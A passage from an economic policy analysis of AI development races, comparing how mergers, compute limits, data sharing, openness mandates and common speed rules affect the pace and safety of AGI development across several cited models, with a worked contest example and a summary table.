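Whether a merger is good can depend on the model, even when the models predict the same effect. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that fewer firms with the same total resources develop AGI more slowly and more safely. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, a firm without a serious rival also slows down, but this is a loss because research in that model isn't dangerous and users want better products.

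A merger between a developer and an application builder removes the fee between them but can tie the builder to a worse model. Under the formulas of Xu and colleagues, with the values in the openness table, such a merger raises welfare only when k is above about 0.18.

Limits on computing power can backfire in a market with few developers. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, smaller budgets always delay AGI, but they make it safer only when there are many firms. A limit on computing for research would also leave developers free to learn from their users, which would favour the developer with the most users.

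A common speed rule is best supported by models in which developers share a risk of catastrophe, such as Gan's. Without that risk, the same rule could be harmful, since Zhang and colleagues find that competing developers already invest less in improving their AI models than society would want. The rule also has to cover every serious rival, because if it slows only the leader, a follower that does enough research of its own can overtake.

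### Why helping followers can make a race more dangerous

A policy that reduces dominance can intensify the race. In the contest for a prize of 100, the leader's effort costs 1 per unit and the follower's costs 2, and together they do 33.3 units of research. If a policy halves the follower's costs, the firms are evenly matched and do 50 units in total. If it doubles the leader's costs instead, they are also evenly matched but do only 25.

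Both policies raise total spending from 44.4 to 50, but the first speeds up research and the second slows it down. Data sharing resembles the first policy because it makes research cheaper for the follower, while restrictions on the leader resemble the second. If faster research leaves less time for safety, the first policy is more dangerous, although it does more for innovation.

Slower research doesn't guarantee safety. If it shrinks the leader's lead, the leader takes fewer precautions in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Consolidation can give a leader a large enough lead to be careful, but it can also make the leader's dominance harder to challenge.

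Some policies may avoid this conflict. In Gan's model, labs slow down if they publish all their findings immediately, because research no longer puts anyone ahead. Data sharing doesn't remove the reward for a better product in the same way. Helping a follower catch up could also make it easier to agree on a slowdown, since firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep pace with safety research together only when neither is ahead.

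A government therefore needs to know whether its policy strengthens followers or reduces the reward for being first. Strengthening followers helps if the main danger is one firm's lasting dominance, but reducing the reward for being first is usually safer if the main danger is a shared catastrophe.

### The policies under five assumptions

In this table, D marks an effect that follows from a model's equations or simulations, and I marks an inference that goes beyond them. "Fixed strength" means developers can't invest in becoming more capable.

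| Policy | Fixed strength | Chosen spending | Strong data feedback | Fast diffusion | Shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory data sharing | I: narrows the gap once | D, Hagiu and Wright: an entrant may compete less for customers | D, Prüfer and Schottmüller: prevents tipping | I: adds little, since followers catch up anyway | I: may speed up a dangerous race |
| Compulsory openness | D, Xu and colleagues: no effect if builders learn little from use | D, Aghion and colleagues: very easy copying removes the reason to invest | D, Xu and colleagues: can lower welfare unless experience is portable | I: rivals already know most of what it would reveal | D, Gan: labs slow down if they publish everything at once |
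| Restrictions on a leader | D, Armstrong and colleagues: a smaller lead makes the leader less careful | D, contest model: less research but a closer contest | D, Sytsma: can delay extreme dominance | D, Gan: the lead shrinks, and the follower slows too | D, Gan: a modest gain if rivals keep racing |
| Mergers | D, Armstrong and colleagues: usually safer | D, Loury, and Lee and Wilde: the effect on each firm's budget depends on how it pays for research | I: one firm dominates sooner | I: dominance is less likely to last | D, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues: safer with the same total resources |
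| Compute limits | I: smaller gaps may make developers less careful | I: developers may spend more on staff or data | I: favours the developer with the most users | I: slowing the leader also slows followers that copy it | D, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues: safer only with many firms |
| Common speed rule | I: a shared safety minimum lowers risk without changing the winner | I: may hold back useful products | I: products still improve through use, which may help the leader | D, Gan: followers outside the rule can catch up | D, Gan: much safer if extra time makes AI safer |
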